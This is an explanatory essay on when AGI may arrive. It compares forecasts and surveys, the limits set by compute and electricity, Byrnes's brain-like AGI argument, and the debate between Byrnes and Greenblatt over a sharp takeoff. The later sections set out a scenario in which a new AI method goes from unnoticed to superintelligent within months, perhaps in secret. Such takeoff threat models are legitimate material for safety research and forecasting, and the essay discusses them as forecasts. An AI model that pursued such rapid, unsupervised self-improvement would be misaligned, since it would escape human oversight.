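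Proponents can answer that agents were recently poor at coding too, and that laboratories could use their records of past research to train models to predict which ideas will work. But a choice of direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and each large experiment provides only one example. Good judgement may still come with scale, as many other abilities have, but there is no published trend line for it like METR's for well-specified tasks.

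### Whether AI could find the missing method

Proponents accept much of Byrnes's case in their reply to him. They argue that if LLM agents automate AI research by 2028, the agents may soon afterwards find the method that supplies whatever LLMs lack, and AGI would arrive about when the LLM optimists predicted.

This is more plausible in AI research than it would be in, say, drug discovery, for two reasons. Agents can test a new learning algorithm on a small network in hours, without a laboratory or patients. And Byrnes himself thinks the core of intelligence is fairly simple, so the missing algorithm may be short enough for agents to find through a large, continuous search.

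The present speed-up would not be enough. If human researchers would need 20 years to find the method, doubling their pace would still leave it ten years away, and finding it within five years would require them to work four times as fast on average. The speed-up would also have to apply to the search for a new learning algorithm, whereas METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company that was improving its existing models.

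A new algorithm might also look bad at first. LLMs have had years of tuning and enormous training runs, so a rival method would probably lose to them on every benchmark in its first small tests. Neural networks were themselves unfashionable for long periods before 2012, and a few researchers persisted because they believed in the idea. Agents told to raise benchmark scores would tend to discard a new method that scored badly. To recognise its promise, they would need the judgement that was found lacking in the November tests. If Byrnes is right, they would also need the ability to build new concepts on top of one another, which he says LLMs will never have.

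The reply is stronger if people supply the idea. A researcher with a hypothesis about how the cortex learns could have agents write the code and test a thousand variations overnight. Byrnes's four premises don't rule this out, because he agrees that LLMs can do this kind of work. How much it would shorten the search depends on how much of the search is programming and testing, and nobody knows whether that is most of it or very little.

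If the method arrives this way and is brain-like, safety researchers will have less time to prepare for it than Byrnes expects.

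## The case for a longer wait, and what forecasters expect

People who expect AGI to arrive after about 2031 have three main reasons. Some think LLMs lack an essential ability, and that AGI won't arrive until someone discovers how to supply it. Some think LLMs could become AGI, but that developers will run short of money, chips and electricity first. Others think real work is much harder than benchmarks suggest, so a model could lead every ranking and still be years from replacing a competent employee. Many sceptics hold more than one of these views, but each needs its own answer, because evidence against one may not apply to another. A new record in mathematics, for example, is no evidence about how soon more power stations can be built.

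### A missing ability

LeCun thinks LLMs won't lead to human-level intelligence because predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works, or let it plan by imagining what its actions would cause. According to the French magazine Alliancy, he was still calling them "not a viable path" to that goal in September 2026. In 2024 he said his own research plan would take at least a decade to reach human-level AI, and probably much longer. He has also advised people to doubt anyone who claims to have found the secret of AGI, himself included.

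Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs learn what people said rather than what happens when the models act. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they have no goal concerning the outside world, so they can't find out during use whether they did the right thing. But he isn't confident that AGI is far off. In 2024 he gave a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, and said they should aim for that date knowing they would probably miss it.

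Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, because he thinks networks alone fail on problems that differ too much from their training data. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

These objections overlap with Byrnes's argument about imitation, and much of the same evidence applies to them. None of them shows when AGI will arrive, because finding a missing ability could take less than a year or thirty years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepts that abilities are missing and still expects AGI soon. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems in April. His forecast was five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May, and 2028 or 2029 in October.

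Many researchers seem to combine the two views as he does. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI. Of these, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would within five years. The sample is small, and some respondents may not have thought hard about whether their answers were consistent.

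Sceptics more often cite a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers called it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A reply under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that most of them could still give it a chance of 10% or more. The survey is therefore a reason to expect that scaling won't produce AGI, but not to ignore the possibility that it will.

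### Compute, money and electricity

Toby Ord, the philosopher who estimated how little information reinforcement learning (RL) supplies, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument is about the cost of RL and doesn't depend on LLMs lacking anything. When RL made up 1% of the cost of training a model, developers could do ten times as much of it and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once RL makes up half the cost, the same increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up RL about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. Nobody can pay for another million-fold increase, which would multiply the total cost by about a million.

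Forecasters often combine training compute and better algorithms into one quantity, effective compute:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. In the same year, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together, using 4.5 for the first figure, these estimates imply that effective compute grew by a factor of about 12.7 each year.

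Developers can't keep increasing compute that fast for long. In the spring, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Four more years of 77% growth would take it to $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of US annual output. Not all of this spending goes to AI, and only part of the AI spending goes to training.

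Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly than spending. Epoch found that the power needed for the largest training runs was roughly doubling each year. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Four doublings would take the largest site to 15 gigawatts by 2030, or about 3% of average US electricity use. The country could generate that much, but new power plants, transmission lines and transformers take years to build. Splitting a training run between several sites would help. In 2024 Epoch judged that a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Its median estimate is that developers will run out of human-written text to train on in 2028.

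AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July. But this growth must slow as well. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and two more such years would take it from $65 billion to $6.5 trillion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects the growth to slow soon and currently estimates it at five to seven times a year.

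Better algorithms could partly offset a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose training compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, while algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 2.8-fold. Effective compute would then grow 4.2-fold a year, which is 57% of the former pace measured in orders of magnitude. Restoring the full pace would require algorithmic efficiency to grow 8.5-fold a year. AI that speeds up research might provide some of that increase. However, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the past gains they could explain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. If other improvements also depend on scale, algorithmic progress will slow when compute growth does.

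The effect on dates depends on when the slowdown starts. If the slowdown starts in January 2028 and time horizons lengthen in step with effective compute, a horizon of one working year would arrive in early 2029 instead of summer 2028 on the four-month trend, a delay of only months. On the seven-month trend, it would arrive in early 2032 instead of spring 2030. Limits on compute are therefore a good reason to expect a longer wait if progress is already on the slower trend or if AGI needs a horizon much longer than a year. They make less difference to someone who accepts the faster trend and thinks year-long software tasks are enough.

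The distribution of possible AGI dates is also lopsided. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that compute and human research labour grow more slowly in the later years of its model, so any delay spreads the remaining probability over more years. Someone can therefore think AGI is quite likely before 2030 but expect a long wait if it hasn't arrived by then.

### From a good demonstration to a reliable worker

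Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thinks LLMs lack abilities, including continual learning, but expects researchers to solve these problems with enough work. His distinctive argument is that reliability improves slowly. A system that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but getting it to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%. He said his team went through two or three such stages in five years at Tesla.

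Small error rates matter because jobs have many steps. If a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its tasks. At 99.9% it will finish 90%, and at 99.99% it will finish 99%. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes does much better, which is one reason these completion rates don't translate directly into a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

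Karpathy regards self-driving as unfinished even where no one is at the wheel, because he says the companies have only moved the person out of passengers' sight, to remote centres that help the cars. Self-driving is a fair comparison for work in which a mistake can kill someone, but less so for coding and office work, where mistakes are easier to catch.

The right standard for AGI also depends on what it is for. Some sceptics say it must learn from as few examples as a person does, but many jobs don't require that. Hassabis sets another demanding standard, which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915. Very few people could pass this test, and most jobs don't require that ability.

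### What each forecast is about

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts several milestones. One is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A more demanding one is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

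One of the group's methods is simple enough to check by hand. It starts from the "uplift", the number of times faster that AI makes software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. In August 2026, Kokotajlo used 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The date would move to early 2030 if d were ten months, or if d stayed at five months and u were 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value.

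Extrapolating from revenue or time horizons gave similar dates, which somewhat encouraged the group. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They concede that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The institute's headline date, 2050, assumes that this happens. On the same assumption,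 experts gave a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Without the assumption, AGI would become more likely than not by roughly 2057.

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts' latest round, published in September 2026, used answers from December 2024. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

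Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The easier one requires a system to pass a Turing test, a test of interpreting ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and to succeed at an old Atari game. The harder one's requirements include passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners and controlling a robot that assembles a model car.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date of forecast | Median |
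|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Not applied consistently | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project: Lifland | Automated coder | Not applied consistently | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project: Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | August 2026 | Before 2030 (60% by January 2030) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Happens before 2100 (80% likely) | April–May 2026, published in June | 2050 |
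| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | Same | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | None | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI, including robotics | None | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 |
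| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation | Same | Same | 2098 |

Until August, some forecasters at the AI Futures Project ignored the possibility that governments would slow AI down, although the group's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for it. The group now forecasts only what would happen if technical obstacles alone limited progress. Its dates are therefore not predictions of when these systems will arrive in a world where laboratories have paused training runs and politicians are debating limits.

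OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher doesn't belong in the table because it is a target. The company has attached no probability to it, and a target can be useful even if the company setting it expects to miss it.

### One system, different verdicts

Suppose a company releases a system in 2029 that writes and maintains software better than any team of engineers. It is also cheap, and does better work than nearly all accountants, tax lawyers and market researchers. But it is a mediocre psychotherapist, handles long negotiations badly and can't control a robot.

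The automated coder would then have arrived, about a year after Kokotajlo's median and before Lifland's. The system would very likely also satisfy Metaculus's easier question. It would fail the harder one because it couldn't assemble the model car, and it wouldn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers every non-physical occupation, including psychotherapy. AI Impacts' milestone would be even further away, since it also covers physical tasks. Forecasts of 2029 and 2050 could therefore both be right if they refer to different events.

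Definitions don't explain the whole spread. "Top-expert-dominating AI" requires more skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, which would suggest a later date, yet Kokotajlo expects it about two decades sooner. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted in August that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Most of this gap is therefore a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The institute's additional conditions on price and availability could account for a few years of it, and a deliberate slowdown for more.

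The AI Impacts survey also suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view that a definition could reveal. An occupation consists almost entirely of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could take over almost any occupation. Yet the two medians, 2042 and 2098, are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. The two dates should be quoted together.

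### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would achieve on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. In the spring of 2026, the institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

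The panel's experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so they expected 2.4 doublings in nearly four years, a doubling time of at least 18 months. The recent doubling time has been four to seven months. They may be right that progress will slow, but it would have to slow sharply and soon for their forecast to be correct.

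Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found that he had been too cautious as well. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2026. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames part of his error on thinking in percentage points. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can rise very quickly.

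The biggest surprise came in mathematics. The median respondent to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, which may take years. In July 2025, Marcus called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's prediction of rapid progress of this kind "pure fantasy".

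Optimists have made bad forecasts too. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, expected AI to overtake radiologists within about five years, but hospitals still employ them. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the industry. Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts, because what they expect in six months tends to take six to 18.

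Some medians have moved later even as benchmark scores rose. Metaculus's median for its harder question was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 by July 2026, so it moved more than a year later in 19 months. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for their scenario, *AI 2027*, because they considered it the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were later. They moved those medians later still during 2025, then earlier in 2026. By the group's own scoring, progress has run at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, so the scenario was too fast but closer than most forecasts.

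In AI Impacts' surveys, by contrast, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Most of that 19-year shift came in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

The record is good evidence that forecasts of benchmark scores should have been higher. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because most of the forecasts that proved too low concerned revenue or problems that a program can score. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to give this a lot of weight. Over nine months, AI beat one benchmark forecast after another, but the experts who answered both surveys raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

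### Sceptical of LLMs, worried about AGI

In October 2025, Byrnes argued at length online with a writer who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%. The writer's main claims were that LLMs did poorly on valuable real-world tasks, that the returns from scaling them were shrinking, and that they had yet to make a novel scientific discovery. The mathematical results of 2026 have since weakened the last claim.

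Byrnes skipped most of this as irrelevant, because he already agreed that LLMs would not become AGI. He objected to the further claim that a better approach, even if someone discovered it soon, was extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI within seven years. He pointed out that in 2018 LLMs were little more than a paper or two and no AI could pass a science test for 13-year-olds, but seven years later LLMs were solving Olympiad problems. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new approach would take seven years or less. He added that he wouldn't have bothered to reply if the writer had said "under 20%" instead of "under 0.1%".

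The writer answered with slower examples. It took about four decades to get from the first description of backpropagation in 1970 to the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, and LeCun expected his own plan to take at least 12 years from publication. Byrnes replied that the relevant idea might already be in an obscure paper from years ago. He also mentioned that Wilbur Wright guessed powered flight was 50 years away, then flew two years later.

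The time from idea to product varies enormously across these examples. This makes 0.1% very hard to defend, though it doesn't support even odds on seven years in particular. The writer conceded that the estimate for a new approach rested on intuition and didn't come with a number.

The two also differed over what the timelines meant for safety work. Byrnes's own median was somewhat later than 2032, but he thought it reasonable to prepare for a danger with a 10% or even a 1% chance of arriving sooner. He said people don't leave a space heater next to the curtains just because a fire isn't guaranteed. The writer replied that the post was only about dates, and that someone could consistently believe AGI was 50 or 100 years away and still want to start preparing now.

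## When brain-like AGI could arrive, and with how much warning

In *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025, Byrnes estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years. He repeated the range in January 2026, adding that it might also take more than 25 years or fewer than 5. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he jokes about how little this commits him to by offering an even-odds bet on "between zero and infinity years". Counted from January 2026, the range runs from 2031 to 2051. He doesn't say how likely he thinks a date outside it is.

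He answers people who find 2031 too early by pointing to how quickly LLMs rose after 2018. Their developers had to build huge data centres and train thousands of specialists, and a new method could use both from the start. For those who find 2051 too late, he says that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time even when they could make money. Suitcases went without wheels for decades, and baseball players got the "torpedo bat" only in 2025. His only reason for doubting that researchers will succeed within five years is his impression of their progress so far.

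The LLM example measures only the time from an early working version to a powerful one. The arrival date depends more on when someone has the idea. Byrnes divides the work into three parts. The first is finding the cortex's learning algorithm, for which he suggested 20 years but would not rule out 5 or 100. The second is working out the innate drives an AGI needs, which he says in *Two subsystems* might take a competent researcher a couple of tries or might turn out to be very hard. The third is implementing, debugging and training the whole system, which he expects to add only a couple of years. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about when someone will discover the learning algorithm, which nobody can reliably predict.

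A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that if LLMs stall, there is no strong reason to expect something better within ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. Another reader replied that cheap computing is new. By his estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 by 2030, so researchers could soon afford to try many ideas at that scale. He still gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if LLM progress stalled. Byrnes has not given a probability for the same period.

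### Whether the brain is too complicated to copy

Some people think 25 years is far too short because the brain is so complicated that nobody will reverse-engineer it this century. Byrnes replies that building brain-like AGI takes only a small part of what a full understanding of the brain would take. His 2022 post *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* compares building it to knowing how to train a convolutional network, a standard program for recognising images, which a student can learn in a few weeks. Fully understanding the brain is like also explaining what every part of the trained network does and mastering the physics of the chips it runs on.

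Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't predict everything the worm does. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain a whole nervous system. It is weaker evidence that a learning rule would be hard to find, because a rule can be short even when the connections it produces are impossible to follow.

Byrnes similarly thinks an AGI would need only a few innate drives. One is curiosity, and machine-learning researchers already have working versions of it. They used one to get programs through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Curiosity alone might lead a system to spend forever on the patterns in clouds, but a classifier that detects human speech could direct its attention to language, and Byrnes calls building one trivial. He leaves out the social instincts because he has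 known high-functioning sociopaths who lacked the usual ones but understood the world perfectly well and could carry out elaborate plans.

The algorithm that brain-like AGI would need is a small part of the brain. This is a good answer to the claim that building such an AGI is impossible this century, but it doesn't support any particular date. Knowing this doesn't help anyone find the algorithm, and neuroscientists can't yet tell which details of the cortex belong to it and which only support it.

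### Who is working on alternatives to LLMs

In early 2026, Byrnes told Liron Shapira that reinforcement learning was "kind of a forgotten backwater these days". But several well-known researchers have left large laboratories to work on alternatives to LLMs.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company in Paris that builds world models. The best demonstration of his approach so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data, by predicting the results of possible movements and choosing those that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. V-JEPA 2 plans with a learned model but has no critic trained on reward, so it has only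 half of what Byrnes means by brain-like. The full design that LeCun published in 2022 has both.

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and left in early 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through RL. MuZero, which he helped create, is still the clearest example of the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind. At DeepMind, Silver and his colleagues also had a program search for its own RL update rule. In 2025 they reported that the rule it found beat every human-designed rule on a standard set of Atari games. If such searches can find more than update rules, a search might find the missing algorithm instead of a neuroscientist.

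Keen Technologies, founded by the game programmer John Carmack, works with Sutton on systems that learn continuously. In 2025, Carmack showed one that watches an Atari screen through a camera and moves a real joystick with motors, so it has to cope with delays that are absent in a simulator. In 2024, Sutton and others had reported a more basic obstacle. Ordinary deep networks trained on a long series of image-recognition tasks gradually lost the ability to learn. Their accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model. Continually resetting a few of the least-used units largely fixed this. Whether Keen's systems are brain-like in Byrnes's sense depends on whether they come to plan with a learned model, as Sutton wants.

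The Thousand Brains Project grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta and takes its ideas directly from the cortex. Its open-source program, Monty, learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them. In tests with 77 simulated household objects, it could learn new ones without forgetting the old. Byrnes says Hawkins is trying to copy only the Learning Subsystem and gives little thought to the drives that would have to go with it. Monty is not an RL agent, so it does not currently meet Byrnes's test, but he would consider a successful copy of the cortex most of the way to brain-like AGI.

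Byrnes also places Dileep George close to his own view of the cortex. In 2017, George's group used a model based on the visual cortex to break the distorted-text puzzles that websites used to keep bots out. On a related test of reading text in photographs, the model needed about 300 times less training data than its competitors.

None of these results comes close to what LLMs can do with language, mathematics or software. Byrnes expects the method that leads to AGI to stay this unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, so he doesn't conclude, as most people would, that AGI by this route is a long way off. His view is hard to test, since another ten years of modest results would fit it as well as a sudden breakthrough would.

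### How much computing power it would take

Byrnes guesses that training a human-level brain-like AGI from random weights would take a thousandth of the computing power developers used for GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². An H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Meta's engineers kept theirs about 40% busy when they trained Llama 3.1. At the same rate, ten of them perform 4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and

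2 × 10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 58 days.

That is about 14,000 chip-hours, or roughly $42,000 at the $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid to train a small model called nanochat. Byrnes expects a training run to take a couple of weeks, which would need about 40 chips instead of ten. A new kind of algorithm might also use much less of the chips' capacity. At 10% utilization, ten chips would need nearly eight months.

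One way to check the figure is to estimate how much computation a human brain does while a child grows up. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. His plausible range ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, eighteen years (5.7 × 10⁸ seconds) comes to 5.7 × 10²³ operations, 28 times Byrnes's figure.

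| Estimate | Total operations | Ten H100s | A thousand H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4 (Byrnes) | 2 × 10²² | 58 days | 14 hours |
| 18 years at 10¹⁴ a second (Byrnes's upper bound for the brain) | 5.7 × 10²² | 5 months | 40 hours |
| 18 years at 10¹⁵ a second (Carlsmith) | 5.7 × 10²³ | 4.5 years | 16 days |
| 18 years at 10¹⁷ a second (top of Carlsmith's range) | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 450 years | 4.5 years |
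| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 160 years | 19 months |

Byrnes's figure is therefore low but within Carlsmith's range. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the project would need the budget of a well-funded start-up rather than a hobbyist's, but still about 35 times less computing power than GPT-4. A developer would need as much computing power as a leading laboratory only if the true figure were near the top of the range.

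Byrnes's further claim that one gaming graphics card might do the training in "many months" is harder to accept. He puts the speed of the RTX 4090, a high-end card from 2022, at 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Even at full speed, it would take nearly eight years to perform 2 × 10²² operations. Finishing in nine months would require an algorithm ten times more efficient still. He presents all of these figures as guesses and has declined to publish some of his reasons for them.

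A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. Most neurons are silent at any moment, and a card processes such scattered signals much more slowly than its headline speed suggests. The post also assumes that someone has already spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. The first working version would probably need far more computing power, and the size of that gap matters a great deal for how sudden the change would be.

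Some of Byrnes's opponents think evolution pretrained the cortex. If they are right, developers would have to reproduce some of that pretraining too, so Carlsmith's method would also underestimate the total.

### The argument for a sharp takeoff

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to go from almost unknown to superintelligent in only 0 to 2 years. He estimates that this would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work, or at most 15 people working for two years. In *AI 2027*, AI systems and people do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress with LLMs.

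Byrnes starts counting when the new method first does something impressive, such as helping with AI research, opening up a large new market, or persuading many people that it is a path to AGI. LLMs reached that stage years ago because they got most of their abilities by imitating people. A system without that shortcut has to work everything out for itself. Until it has learned nearly everything a capable adult has, LLMs will be better at everything it can do, so it will attract little money or attention. Byrnes thinks that by the time it becomes useful, its developers will have solved nearly every problem between them and superintelligence.

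His analogy for this is AlphaZero, which began with random moves and took a relatively long time to play as well as a good amateur. It then needed only more of the same training to go far beyond any human. Developers would have many easy ways to improve a brain-like AGI that had reached human level. They could give it more simulated neurons, run it faster, copy it, combine what the copies had learned, or make it more interested in ideas than in gossip. If they got stuck, they could consult the 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the brain's details.

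Low computing costs would shorten the process further. A team that could train a new version in two weeks for the price of a car could try many versions in a year. It wouldn't need customers to pay for the next training run, so it might never release a product. Byrnes thinks a single training run might begin with a system nobody cared about and end with a superintelligence. The superintelligence he has in mind might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, but could spend a day reading and experimenting and then understand it better than any human expert.

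None of this requires AI to improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly it resists improvement. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect a fast takeoff because AI researchers will multiply the effort faster than the problems get harder. Byrnes expects one because, once someone has the right algorithm, the remaining problems will be easy. An AI good enough to speed up the research would arrive near the end and could shorten only what was left.

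People could choose to go slowly, but Byrnes thinks that would require a single group with a large lead and excellent secrecy, and would gain months at best.

### The reply: weaker versions come first

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted the most detailed reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the new method to work badly before it works well. Developers would probably combine it with LLMs, so it would speed up existing trends rather than suddenly replace them. They would also run it on enormous clusters long before anyone had made it efficient. He thinks a company with a large data centre would have used the method to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

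He isn't persuaded that a simple core means quick progress. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet it took many years to get from the idea to today's models. Another reader supported him with an argument from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's algorithm is probably a series of improvements that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI, and then need years to find the rest.

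A third reader answered that copying is different from evolving. Steam engines improved in small steps, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may find that it does nothing until the last part is in place. Byrnes added that he did not dispute that early versions would work worse. He claims only that they would be too weak to impress anyone who already had LLMs.

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree most sharply about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers would train the new system on as much human text as they could, perhaps 10²⁶ operations' worth, because this would bring useful results sooner. Human brains don't learn that way, but he sees no reason why an artificial one couldn't. Byrnes thinks training it to imitate text would do harm. In his example, Alice learns by asking Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand. If a module in her brain made her repeat his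 words in similar situations, she would sound more knowledgeable but understand less. Greenblatt replies that LLMs learn more than which phrases to repeat, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better at other tasks. Byrnes is relying on an intuition rather than a result. AlphaGo is a counterexample of sorts, because DeepMind first trained it to imitate human games, then improved it with RL, and it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, came the following year.

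### What the Go programs show

Greenblatt also questions the AlphaZero comparison. Chess programs took about 30 years to get from beating amateurs in 1967 to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, so machines do not always pass quickly through the human range. For Go, he put a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above. He estimated from published training curves that a tenfold increase in computation improved AlphaGo Zero by 2 to 4 standard deviations. Closing the 5.5-point gap between skilled and strongly superhuman play would therefore take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching the skilled level.

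Progress on the curves themselves looks faster than that. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to beyond the best, with less than three times the computation. Greenblatt thinks this exaggerates the speed, partly because a program designed to reach only the lower level could have done so with less computation. For AI in general, he expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation once systems match top humans. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much computation.

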